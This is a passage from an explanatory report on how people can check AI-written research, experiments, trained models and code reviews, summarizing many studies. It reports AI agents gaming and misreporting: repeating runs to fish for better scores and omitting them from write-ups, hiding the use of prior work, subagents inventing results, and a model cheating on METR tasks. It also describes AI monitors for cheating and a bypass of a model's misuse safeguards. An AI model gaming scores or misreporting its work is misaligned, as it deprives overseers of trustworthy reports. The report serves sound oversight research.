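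DeMillo and Lipton want the producers of AI-written proofs to go through the same process as everyone else. They suggest that a company choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain the result and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so the proposal would exclude no one, but it would limit the flow of results to what the company's own people can explain. Some open-source reviewers similarly want to limit how many AI-written pull requests one contributor can have open. Companies don't have to accept such a limit. Under arXiv's limit of two papers a month, a single submitter would have needed 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, but OpenAI put them on GitHub, which has no such rule.

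## Can people judge machine-run experiments and the models they produce?

No program can check an experiment the way Lean checks a proof. Even if the code runs correctly and every number in the paper matches its output, the conclusion can be wrong because the data were unsuitable or the comparison was unfair. A reviewer has to judge whether the question makes sense, whether the data can answer it, whether the new method was compared with a decent alternative, and whether the paper claims more than the results support. Rerunning the experiment may take days on expensive hardware, and it repeats any mistake in the design.

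People also have more to judge. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI has risen since the company began tracking it in January 2025 and reached a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

### Good engineering, bad conclusions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and graphics processors (GPUs) for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers, and so knew the questions extremely well, then graded the agents' papers like conference submissions. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

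The agents handled the engineering competently, repairing faulty GPU machines, running hundreds of experiments and supplying code to reproduce the results. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw logs and the code, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their findings look better. Subagents invented or misreported results in five cases, but the agent in charge caught them all before the final draft.

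A reviewer who checked only the code would probably have approved both projects. The serious faults were in the choice of evidence. One agent had to design a method to detect when new data differ from what a model was built for. It tested a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the original author who reviewed this paper, called that "a huge leap". The other paper studied personality traits in language models, and its reviewer, David Africa, objected that the five main traits looked hand-picked. A reviewer has to know which other traits the agent could have tested to notice that.

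This kind of grading takes days per paper, so the study covers only two. Ordinary conference reviewers spend much less time, and their verdicts are not very consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

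Both reviewers found the agents' papers hard to follow, even after the researchers had asked the agents for a more readable version. AI reviewers had already raised many of the human experts' objections during the project, and the agents had mostly responded by adding caveats. These may have made the papers more accurate, but they also gave readers more to get through before reaching the main problem.

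The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The verdicts were so clear that these biases probably didn't determine them, but two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research.

### Lucky runs

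In the NeurIPS study, experts could find the main faults by reading the papers. A study by the research group Epoch AI found faults that were largely hidden in the papers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how agents, each with 3,000 GPU-hours, tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen.

GPT-5.6 Sol did best. On a generous assessment, its method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that followed the rules. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although its write-up implied that it had.

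Both agents had inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs. Training is partly random, so the same method scores slightly differently each time, and an agent that reports its best score will seem to have made progress. Suppose a useless method's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of many runs will almost certainly score above 50.

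| Identical runs | Best score, on average | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 52.3 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 53.7 | 3.7 |
| 150 | 55.3 | 5.3 |

A reviewer who sees a score of 53.7 needs to know how many runs produced it. Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. The problem was visible in the transcripts, which record the agents' reasoning and actions. In one, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

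The transcripts also showed that the agents had based their methods on existing work that they barely acknowledged in their write-ups. In a follow-up test, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored highest with a method derived from the human one, which it had probably seen in training. It didn't mention this in its write-up, but the records showed that it had searched the starting code for the human method's abbreviation.

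Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which reduces the value of delegating it. Reading the transcripts worked partly because the agents stated their motives. If they hadn't, a reviewer could still have counted the training runs, but would have found it harder to tell whether an agent was fishing for a good score or honestly trying to replicate a result.

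Concealed faults may be common. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that an assessment of 135 AI-generated papers found integrity defects in 84% of them. None met all the criteria scientists had set. The article presents the result as evidence that checking only the final manuscript has limits.

### How often do experts agree?

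Reviewers could save time by stopping weak projects before anyone runs them, if they can recognize which ones are weak. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement by having AI models pick the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model, Fable 5, matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

That 77% measures agreement between people. Ten safety researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each group of three proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

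Baig and colleagues then kept only the clearest cases, the pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. The researcher's preference in each pair became the "correct" answer.

To estimate how well other experts would do, Baig and colleagues used scores from the two researchers in the other discussion pair. In this invented example, the confident researcher gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2. The other two gave A a 4 and a 2, and gave B a 3 and a 2. Drawing one of their scores for each proposal at random has four equally likely results:

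| A's score | B's score | Matches the "correct" answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | No |
| 2 | 2 | Tie, not counted |

The match rate for this pair is two out of three, and across the benchmark it was 77%. The method is a bit artificial because the two scores may come from different people, one of whom may be a harsher marker. Agreement was 83% when Baig and colleagues used only pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, but that left just 50 of the 92 pairs.

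Both figures come from cases chosen because someone was sure of the answer, so they overstate how well experts would judge a typical batch of proposals. The benchmark also doesn't test whether the projects experts preferred would have worked better, so a model could in principle disagree with the experts and be right.

Discussion alone did not produce a consensus. Across all levels of confidence, agreement between researchers in different discussion pairs was 53% before the discussions and 49% after. It rose to 68% only when researchers were strongly confident after talking. A laboratory that wants a second opinion on a proposal should probably ask how confident the reviewer is.

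Some of the disagreements came from mistakes that more time might fix. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More came from differences of opinion, which more careful reading is unlikely to settle. Researchers had different expectations about how AI systems would behave or whether a technique would work (23%), or they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21%).

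A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, too little to form a considered opinion. Even at that pace, the schedule adds up to about 90 hours of expert time, or roughly an hour for each of the 92 pairs left after filtering.

AI models can't yet take over this work. With only 92 pairs, a model could easily score from 40% to 60% by guessing, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance. Some models changed their preference when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests doesn't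 seem to guarantee good judgement of proposals.

Reviewers can't rely on polished writing as a sign of a good idea. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written research proposals with papers that researchers published later. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human work on presentation and furthest behind on expected success.

### When a program can keep score

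*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) avoided much of this difficulty by studying problems with measurable targets. Agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth), in small open models. Public benchmarks already existed for these failures, so a program could rank the agents' methods.

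For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

**share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)**

A model that rises from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the program combined the shares of the gap closed on each using a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark, 60% on another and none on a third, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't win by doing very well on two benchmarks and ignoring the third.

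The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures where the researchers had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated its score.

The agents produced 1,601 methods in total. A person who spent half an hour reading each method's code and write-up would need about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. AI monitors reviewed the methods instead. Before each training run, one monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another compared the code with the agent's description of the method, which the agent had to write before seeing any results. Afterwards, another monitor searched the full records for cheating.

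The monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. Most were reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. The true rate could be higher, because an AI model also made the final decision on each flagged case, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many cheats the monitors missed. They also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

People still had to choose which failures to study, decide which shortcuts counted as cheating, and judge how well the benchmarks represent behaviour in real use. The researchers hid one benchmark per failure from the agents, and the top methods improved results on those too, which makes it less likely that the agents had merely learned the tests. But the checks for side effects on the models' abilities covered only mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so a method that ruined another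 ability, such as translation, could still have ranked first.

High scores from unusual methods also need closer review. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions by research agents to AI engineering tasks, and only three still counted as novel after manual review. When agents departed from standard techniques, they had more often exploited a loophole in the scoring than found a valid new approach.

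### What people can inspect in a trained model

The product of such research is often a trained model. People can examine several kinds of evidence about it, and each has gaps.

| Evidence | What a person can find | What a person can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The goal of training, the settings, forbidden data sources | What the model actually learned |
| Training data | Errors, private information, harmful examples | The combined effect of examples that look harmless |
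| Test scores | Results on the chosen tasks | Untested behaviour, faulty scoring, lucky runs |
| Samples of behaviour | How the model acts in particular cases | Rare failures, and changes in behaviour outside tests |

Training data can be small enough for one person to read. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 do part of the safety training of a stronger model, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. At a minute per example, one person could read all 2,400 in a 40-hour week. Tülu 3, a published training process for open models, uses roughly 300,000 pairs of responses, which would take about two and a half years to read at the same pace.

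Reviewers would still need to do more than read the examples before approving the model. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to respond consistently, which sounds harmless, can strengthen its existing bad tendencies. They therefore tested each method for all ten failures and rejected any that made one significantly worse.

The public may not learn that a machine did some of the training. OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in OpenAI's 81-page system card, which describes the models' testing and safety.

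### Judging the test records

Even when a person has the complete test records, the score can depend on a judgement about what happened. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated on some of the tasks, and R&D World lists how the estimate changes depending on how those attempts are counted.

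| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems reasonable, but someone who saw only one of the three numbers would not have known how much depended on METR's judgement.

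Scores can also change after publication. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's reported hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours. Four other measures changed too. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would represent its best estimate of the available model's performance. The corrections may well have been right, but readers of the announcement could not check either version.

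Outside testers may not be able to examine the version that customers get. The UK AI Security Institute found a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse in hacking after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Its position was somewhat like that of the Bashi AI engineer whose approvals covered earlier versions of the code.

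OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 300 randomly chosen answers still can't rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred. The answers may also come from situations unlike those in which the model will be used.

To calculate human review coverage for a new model, an outsider would need to know how many test records staff opened and how long they spent on them. Nobody seems to have measured either across the industry. The detection rate is just as uncertain, though researchers could estimate it by planting faults in evaluation records, such as a mislabelled success or an undisclosed rerun, and counting how many the reviewers find. None of the studies of agents' research described here tested human reviewers this way, so there is no equivalent of the 39% figure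 from the experiment with silent defects in code.

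## Do AI reviewers reduce the work left to people?

An AI reviewer can read every pull request within minutes after it arrives, however many there are. Whether this saves people work depends largely on what the team lets the AI reviewer decide.

### What an AI reviewer does

GitHub released Copilot Reviewer in February 2025. It summarizes a pull request, comments on particular lines and suggests revisions, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026). A human maintainer still decides whether to merge.

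Newer AI reviewers can also explore the codebase. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers the pull request's title and description, the changed lines and a copy of the repository. The reviewers opened files, searched for related code and listed their findings, most severe first. Like people, they worked mostly by reading. Reading and searching made up 75% of their steps, and running code only 8%.

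Some teams require code changes to pass an AI review. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested a reviewer that can write and run its own tests and must pass or fail each change. Its instructions allow it to fail a change only for an unmet requirement or a defect that matters. Anything else it notices, such as poor style, goes into the feedback.

People can leave a change unread only if the AI reviewer is allowed to approve it, and then any mistakes it misses go into the codebase. If the AI reviewer only comments, people still have to read the code, and they have to check the comments too. If it can block changes, someone has to deal with the blocked ones. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that the company with the AI mandate kept pace partly by letting AI review and automatic approval replace people on some changes.

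Most developers use AI as an aid when they review code. Of the 2,590 respondents to the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 82% had used AI for their own reviewing. The most common use was to understand a change (79%). Some had AI draft comments and posted the ones they agreed with (46%), and some let it post comments automatically (23%).

### The 2024 experiment

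An early controlled experiment on AI-assisted review, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), had discouraging results. In it, 29 professional developers reviewed small programs of 75 to 528 lines in which the researchers had planted problems. In a third of the 72 reviews, the developer started without an existing review. In another third, they started from a review by GPT-4. In the rest, they started from one that the researchers had written but presented as machine-generated, and that listed every planted problem.

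| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| All problems reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken, average | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points, so their reviews got longer, but the additions were mostly minor. The developers found no more of the planted problems, which outside developers had rated as the most severe. They also saved no time, although the time differences could be due to chance.

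GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers found half of the problems without help, so finding half of the remaining 58% would have brought them to about 71%. They still found only 50% with GPT-4's review because they concentrated on the places it had marked, and the review seems to have replaced part of their own search. Reviewers who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371 different lines between them, compared with 484 for unaided reviewers.

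The result for the complete review doesn't depend on how good the model was, so it still holds even though GPT-4 is long out of date. Developers given a perfect list of problems took no less time, since they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. They had never used the tool and had no reason to trust it. After months of correct comments, they might well check less and finish sooner, but with the loss of attention that Bainbridge described.

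The experiment had only 24 reviews in each condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate saving. Most of the planted problems concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, so the finding about severe defects rests on a fairly small number of actual bugs.

### Do later tools save time?

At about the same time, the home-appliance company Beko was using a GPT-4 reviewer in everyday work. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 4,335 pull requests from three Beko projects, 1,568 of them opened after the tool arrived. Developers marked 73.8% of the AI's comments as resolved. But the average pull request took 8 hours 20 minutes to close, up from 5 hours 52 minutes. People wrote about as many comments per pull request as before (0.28, down from 0.31), and the AI added another 3.65.

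One of the three projects did get faster, with closing time falling by about half. Human comments there fell from 0.37 to 0.08 per pull request. The AI may have dealt with the problems people used to point out, or people may have stopped looking. One Beko developer feared that colleagues would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the company could explain the results in both the faster project and the slower ones.

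*Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a controlled experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut average review time by 23%. In the 2026 survey for *Level Up!*, 68% of developers said AI had made their reviewing faster, 11% said it had made it slower, and 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews. Still, 89% said they had checked whether the AI's comments were valid or relevant.

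Yet the developers in that survey who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume. Even when each review gets faster, the total work can grow if the number or size of changes grows by more.

People may also prefer a form of help that makes them search less widely. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) tested two tools with ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar. One gave them an AI review before they started, and the other only answered their questions. The researchers designed the second partly to avoid the narrowing that Tufano and colleagues had found. Developers generally preferred the first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, but the study did not measure which tool helped them find more defects.

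### The lights-off benchmark

A "lights-off" factory has no people in it. In software, the term means that AI both writes and reviews the code, with little or no human supervision. To test whether AI review is good enough for that, Yang and colleagues collected 1,800 past changes that had each introduced a known bug, 1,000 from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large private codebases at one company.

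A human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge in half of the open-source cases, and in the rest it was reported and fixed only after the merge. The AI reviewers weren't told that there was a bug. A panel of three AI models judged whether any of the first five findings described the bug. The table shows the detection rates for four of the ten models tested.

| AI reviewer | Bugs people caught before merge | Bugs found after merge | Average | Cost per review |
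|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | $1.22 |

The top detection rate among these models rose by 24 percentage points between February 2026, when Opus 4.6 was the best, and July, when Opus 5 was. Stronger models have come out since.

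The paper compares the 71.9% with 50% for people alone and 82.1% for both together. The 50% follows from the study's design, in which half of the cases are bugs that people caught, so it doesn't measure how often people detect bugs. The 82.1% is that half plus the 64.2% of the other half that AI caught. The cases leave out bugs that nobody noticed, so both people and AI probably catch a smaller share of bugs in practice.

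The benchmark doesn't measure a false-alarm rate either, because each change has one known bug and the researchers did not judge whether the other findings were right. Opus 5 wrote about six findings per review, and a reader who stopped early would have missed many of the known bugs.

| Findings read | Known bugs found by Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| First only | 42% |
| First three | 63% |
| First five | 72% |
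| First ten | 77% |

Opus 5's reviews averaged nearly 1,200 words. A team with 100 pull requests a week would get about 118,000 words of review, which would take roughly eight hours to read at 240 words a minute. Checking whether the findings are true would take more time. The changes it reviewed all contained a bug, so reviews of ordinary changes may be shorter. Still, many teams could pay the $300 more easily than they could find eight hours a week for reading.

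On the private codebases, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in those codebases were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of the project, other files or the running program. Large changes and those that mixed several kinds of files were also harder to review.

The six leading models usually looked in the right place even when they missed the bug. They opened the file with the bug in 96% of runs and commented on that file in 80%, but identified the bug in only 56%. Sometimes the code author's explanation misled them. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both described what the condition was supposed to do. People are vulnerable to the same mistake when they rely on an agent's description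 of its own work.

Yang and colleagues conclude that human review can be dropped only for narrow changes with little at stake. For anything consequential, they want an accountable person to make the final decision. The evidence supports this for the models they tested, although a detection rate alone doesn't show how much risk a team should accept.

### An AI reviewer as a gate

Shen and colleagues ran a test relevant to automatic approval. They took 90 agent-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All had passed the original tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 had silent defects and 35 were correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering.

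More effort helped the AI reviewers. Opus 5.5, the largest model, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no other combination of model and effort had a lower rate. Across all 810 reviews, they accepted 290 of 495 wrong patches (59%) and rejected 27 of 315 correct ones (9%).

To see what this means for the people behind the gate, suppose 1,000 patches arrive and 16.7% are wrong, the share Shen and colleagues found among passing Django patches from a large set of agents. Applying the average rates gives:

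| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate accepts | 98 | 762 | 860 |
| Gate rejects | 69 | 71 | 140 |

The share of accepted patches that are wrong falls from 16.7% to 11.4%. People would examine the 140 rejected patches, about half of which are fine, instead of all 1,000, but 98 wrong patches would go in without human review. Opus 5.5 at high effort would let through about 75.

The labels on 32 of the 55 wrong patches are disputable because the original request may not require what the stricter test checks, so an AI reviewer could reasonably have accepted some of them. Two of the paper's authors work for a company that makes a tool with such a gate, which makes their conclusion that no setting is a strong gate more credible. People are not obviously better at this, since programmers fixed 39% of the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, but the two studies used such different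 tasks that their rates don't show whether people or AI reviewers do better.

### Copilot and the maintainers' workload

These tests hold the number of changes fixed. In a real project, AI review may also affect how much people submit. Xu and colleagues compared 689 maintainers who began to get Copilot reviews on pull requests they handled with 1,902 who did not. The data cover Python projects with at least 100 stars, from March 2024 to February 2026. They used a staggered difference-in-differences method, as in the study of the company with the mandate.

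After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each. If both averages apply to the same people, they had about a quarter more comments to deal with. The effects differed between pull requests from people and those from bots (accounts run by software).

| | From people | From bots |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests each maintainer reviewed | +8% | +5% |
| Lines added per pull request | −14% | +4% |
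| Rate of merging, compared with pull requests Copilot did not review | +4% | −21% |

Xu and colleagues think that fast, predictable feedback makes contributing easier, so more pull requests arrive, but maintainers still have to decide whether to merge them. Human submissions jumped in the first month and later fell below those in the comparison group. Bot submissions kept rising and took longer to merge. Copilot's speed advantage also shrank as pull requests got larger.

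The part about bots is less convincing. Most of these bots follow fixed rules, for instance to update a project's dependencies, so the prospect of feedback can't motivate them. Accounts run by AI agents made only 1.7% of the pull requests. Xu and colleagues suggest that contributors shift work to bots, but a simpler explanation is that maintainers who turned on Copilot turned on other automation at the same time. Maintainers may also have adopted Copilot because they expected a busy period.

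The study counts pull requests and comments, not hours. If Copilot had shortened each review by a tenth, 10% more reviews would have taken about the same time as before. Maintainers might have handled more pull requests because each one became easier. It is fair to conclude that AI review did not reduce the number of items waiting for these maintainers, but its effect on their time is unknown.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

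A second AI reviewer can catch defects the first one misses, but how much it helps depends on how often both miss the same ones. Suppose each reviewer finds 80% of defects. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second finds 80% of what the first missed, and together they miss 20% × 20% = 4%. If they miss exactly the same defects, together they still miss 20%.

Most pairs will be somewhere in between. If q is the share of defects each one misses and r is the correlation between their misses (0 for unrelated and 1 for identical), then:

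**share missed by both = q² + r × q × (1 − q)**

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Escaped per 1,000 defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 40 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 80 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 120 |
| 1 | 20% | 200 |

Even a correlation of 0.25 doubles the number of defects that escape. The same reasoning applies when an AI writes the code and a similar AI reviews it. If the writer misapplies a rule because of its training, the reviewer may misapply it too.

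The lights-off benchmark gives a rough measure of how often people and AI miss the same bugs. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught but only 64.2% of those they had missed. Together they missed 17.9% of the bugs, compared with about 14% if their misses had been unrelated, which works out to a correlation of about 0.17 between their misses. So a person and an AI reviewer overlap somewhat in what they miss but still make a fairly good pair. People were relatively better at finding maintainability problems, and AI at finding severe bugs.

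Several AI reviewers together found fewer bugs than expected. Yang and colleagues had an agent merge the reviews of three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Each model alone found 56% to 58% of the bugs. If their misses had been unrelated, the three together would have found 92%. The merged reviews found 60%, slightly less than when all three reviews came from the same model. Missing the same bugs is probably only part of the reason, because the merging agent also discarded some findings.

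In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) looked for mistakes that AI reviewers share. He first planted five textbook bugs, such as an error in the leap-year rule, and Claude found all of them in every attempt. He then planted errors that count as errors only under the rules of a particular profession, without telling the reviewers those rules. In the last of his three experiments, four AI tools made five attempts to find each error.

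| Planted error | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the natural-gas trading day | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

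Nineteen of the twenty results are all or nothing, so running the same tool again would hardly have helped. Switching tools helped with the fuel reserves, because only Gemini detected that the code had swapped the rules for jet and piston aircraft. No combination of tools helped with the medical rule that a code for an external cause, such as an accident, can't be the main diagnosis.

These experiments are far too small to estimate a rate. Zietsman chose the errors to test his theory, a Claude agent built the experiments, and two of the four tools used Anthropic models. The tests he wrote from the professional rules caught every error, but he knew where the errors were. Because he had planted them, the results show what AI reviewers fail to recognize, but not whether an AI writer would have made the same mistakes. A programmer with no training in medical coding would presumably have missed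 that rule too. The practical lesson is to find a reviewer who knows something the others don't, or at least to give the AI reviewer the relevant rule.

### Should agents replace human reviewers?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that people no longer need to review every change because agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost. He thinks the common arrangement, in which AI writes code and people must approve it, is a dead end because tired reviewers approve whatever looks right while the queue grows. He would let agents approve most features, fixes and updates, and reserve human review for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must answer for the decision.

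He offers no new data, and his evidence on AI review comes largely from studies several years old. The lights-off benchmark supports his argument better. Of every 100 known bugs in those open-source changes, human reviewers caught about 10 that Opus 5 would have missed, and Opus 5 could have caught 32 that they missed. A team that had to choose between human and AI review might reasonably choose the AI, at least for finding bugs in similar code.

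His claim that human review provides no real assurance goes too far. It fits the company with the mandate, where silent approvals multiplied, better than it fits the hundreds of firms in Chen and Stratton's data, where review effort grew along with the code. He also calls agent reviews instantaneous and deterministic (the same input always gives the same result), but Opus 5 took almost ten minutes per review, and Amazon Q found one of Zietsman's errors in only two of five attempts.

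Monperrus accepts that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family may have the same blind spots. To reduce missed defects in general, he proposes that several independent agents must all approve a change before it is merged. This would catch more defects, but any one agent could block a correct change. If three agents each independently rejected 9% of correct changes, the team would have to review about a quarter of its correct changes. If the agents' mistakes overlapped, they would raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer additional defects.

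Finding defects is only one purpose of review. Zhong and colleagues found that more than 95% of AI comments in open-source projects concern defects or code improvement, while human reviewers also ask how the code works, discuss tests and pass on knowledge. Projects adopted only 16.6% of the AI's suggested changes, a significantly lower rate than for human suggestions. Checking style is the easiest part of review to hand over, since ordinary software already enforces much of it.

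Monperrus thinks agents can transfer knowledge by writing explanations and up-to-date documentation at every merge. These would help someone who needs to understand the code, but a team may never read them. In the *Level Up!* survey, 62% said their review conversations now felt less like mentoring, and half said review had become less useful for learning new ways to code. Respondents were split on whether it had become less valuable for understanding the codebase (43% agreed and 38% disagreed). One developer hesitated to fully automate reviewing because it was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". Monperrus recognizes part of this loss and recommends pair programming and mentoring, which also take experienced people's time.

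Monperrus and Yang's team would both let agents handle small changes and keep people for important ones, though their papers' titles suggest a wider disagreement. They differ over ordinary features and bug fixes, which Monperrus would leave to agents. People would step in when an agent reports that it is uncertain or when a change crosses a set level of risk. In Zietsman's fuel-reserve example, Claude was wrong in all five attempts and stated the swapped rule as fact each time. Under Monperrus's approach, a person would have seen that change only if someone had already marked the code as high-risk.

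## How can people check more work while reading less of it?

If people can't read everything agents produce, they need ways to learn a lot from a little reading. This seems possible mainly because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this the "asymmetry of verification" in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* and gives Sudoku as an example.

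A hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking a completed one takes a few minutes. The checker confirms that it keeps the printed clues and that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9, and doesn't need to know how the solver got there. Some programs are just as easy to check. A function that determines whether a year from 1900 to 2100 is a leap year has only 201 possible inputs, so a test can compare every answer with a published calendar and nobody has to read the code.

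Both tasks have a complete definition of a right answer, which most work lacks. The essay *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists coding, mathematics and web search as easy to check, because people can run the code, put the proof through a checker such as Lean, or click the link. But a working link shows only that the page exists, and the billing function in the earlier experiment ran without errors even though it ignored refunds.

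People cannot test a requirement that was never written down, such as who may see the records in an exported file. Long-term design is hard to check because its quality depends on what the team will need to change in two years. In research, even experts may disagree about what a good answer looks like, as the safety researchers in *TASTE* did.

### Leike, Wentworth and Christiano

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a 2022 essay by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, applies the argument to research. Leike wanted AI systems to do most of the work of making AI safe while people evaluated the results. As evidence that this could work, he noted that a NeurIPS conference paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet two separate committees agree on 77% of decisions.

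Kirgis and colleagues cited the same kind of experiment to show how inconsistent reviewers are. Much of the 77% agreement would be expected by chance, because the committees reject most papers. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on about 63% of them.

Leike also named cases where checking work can be harder than doing it. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether someone forged it. If an AI system deliberately hides a flaw in code, a reviewer may miss it, and if the code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it could be easier than finding the flaw.

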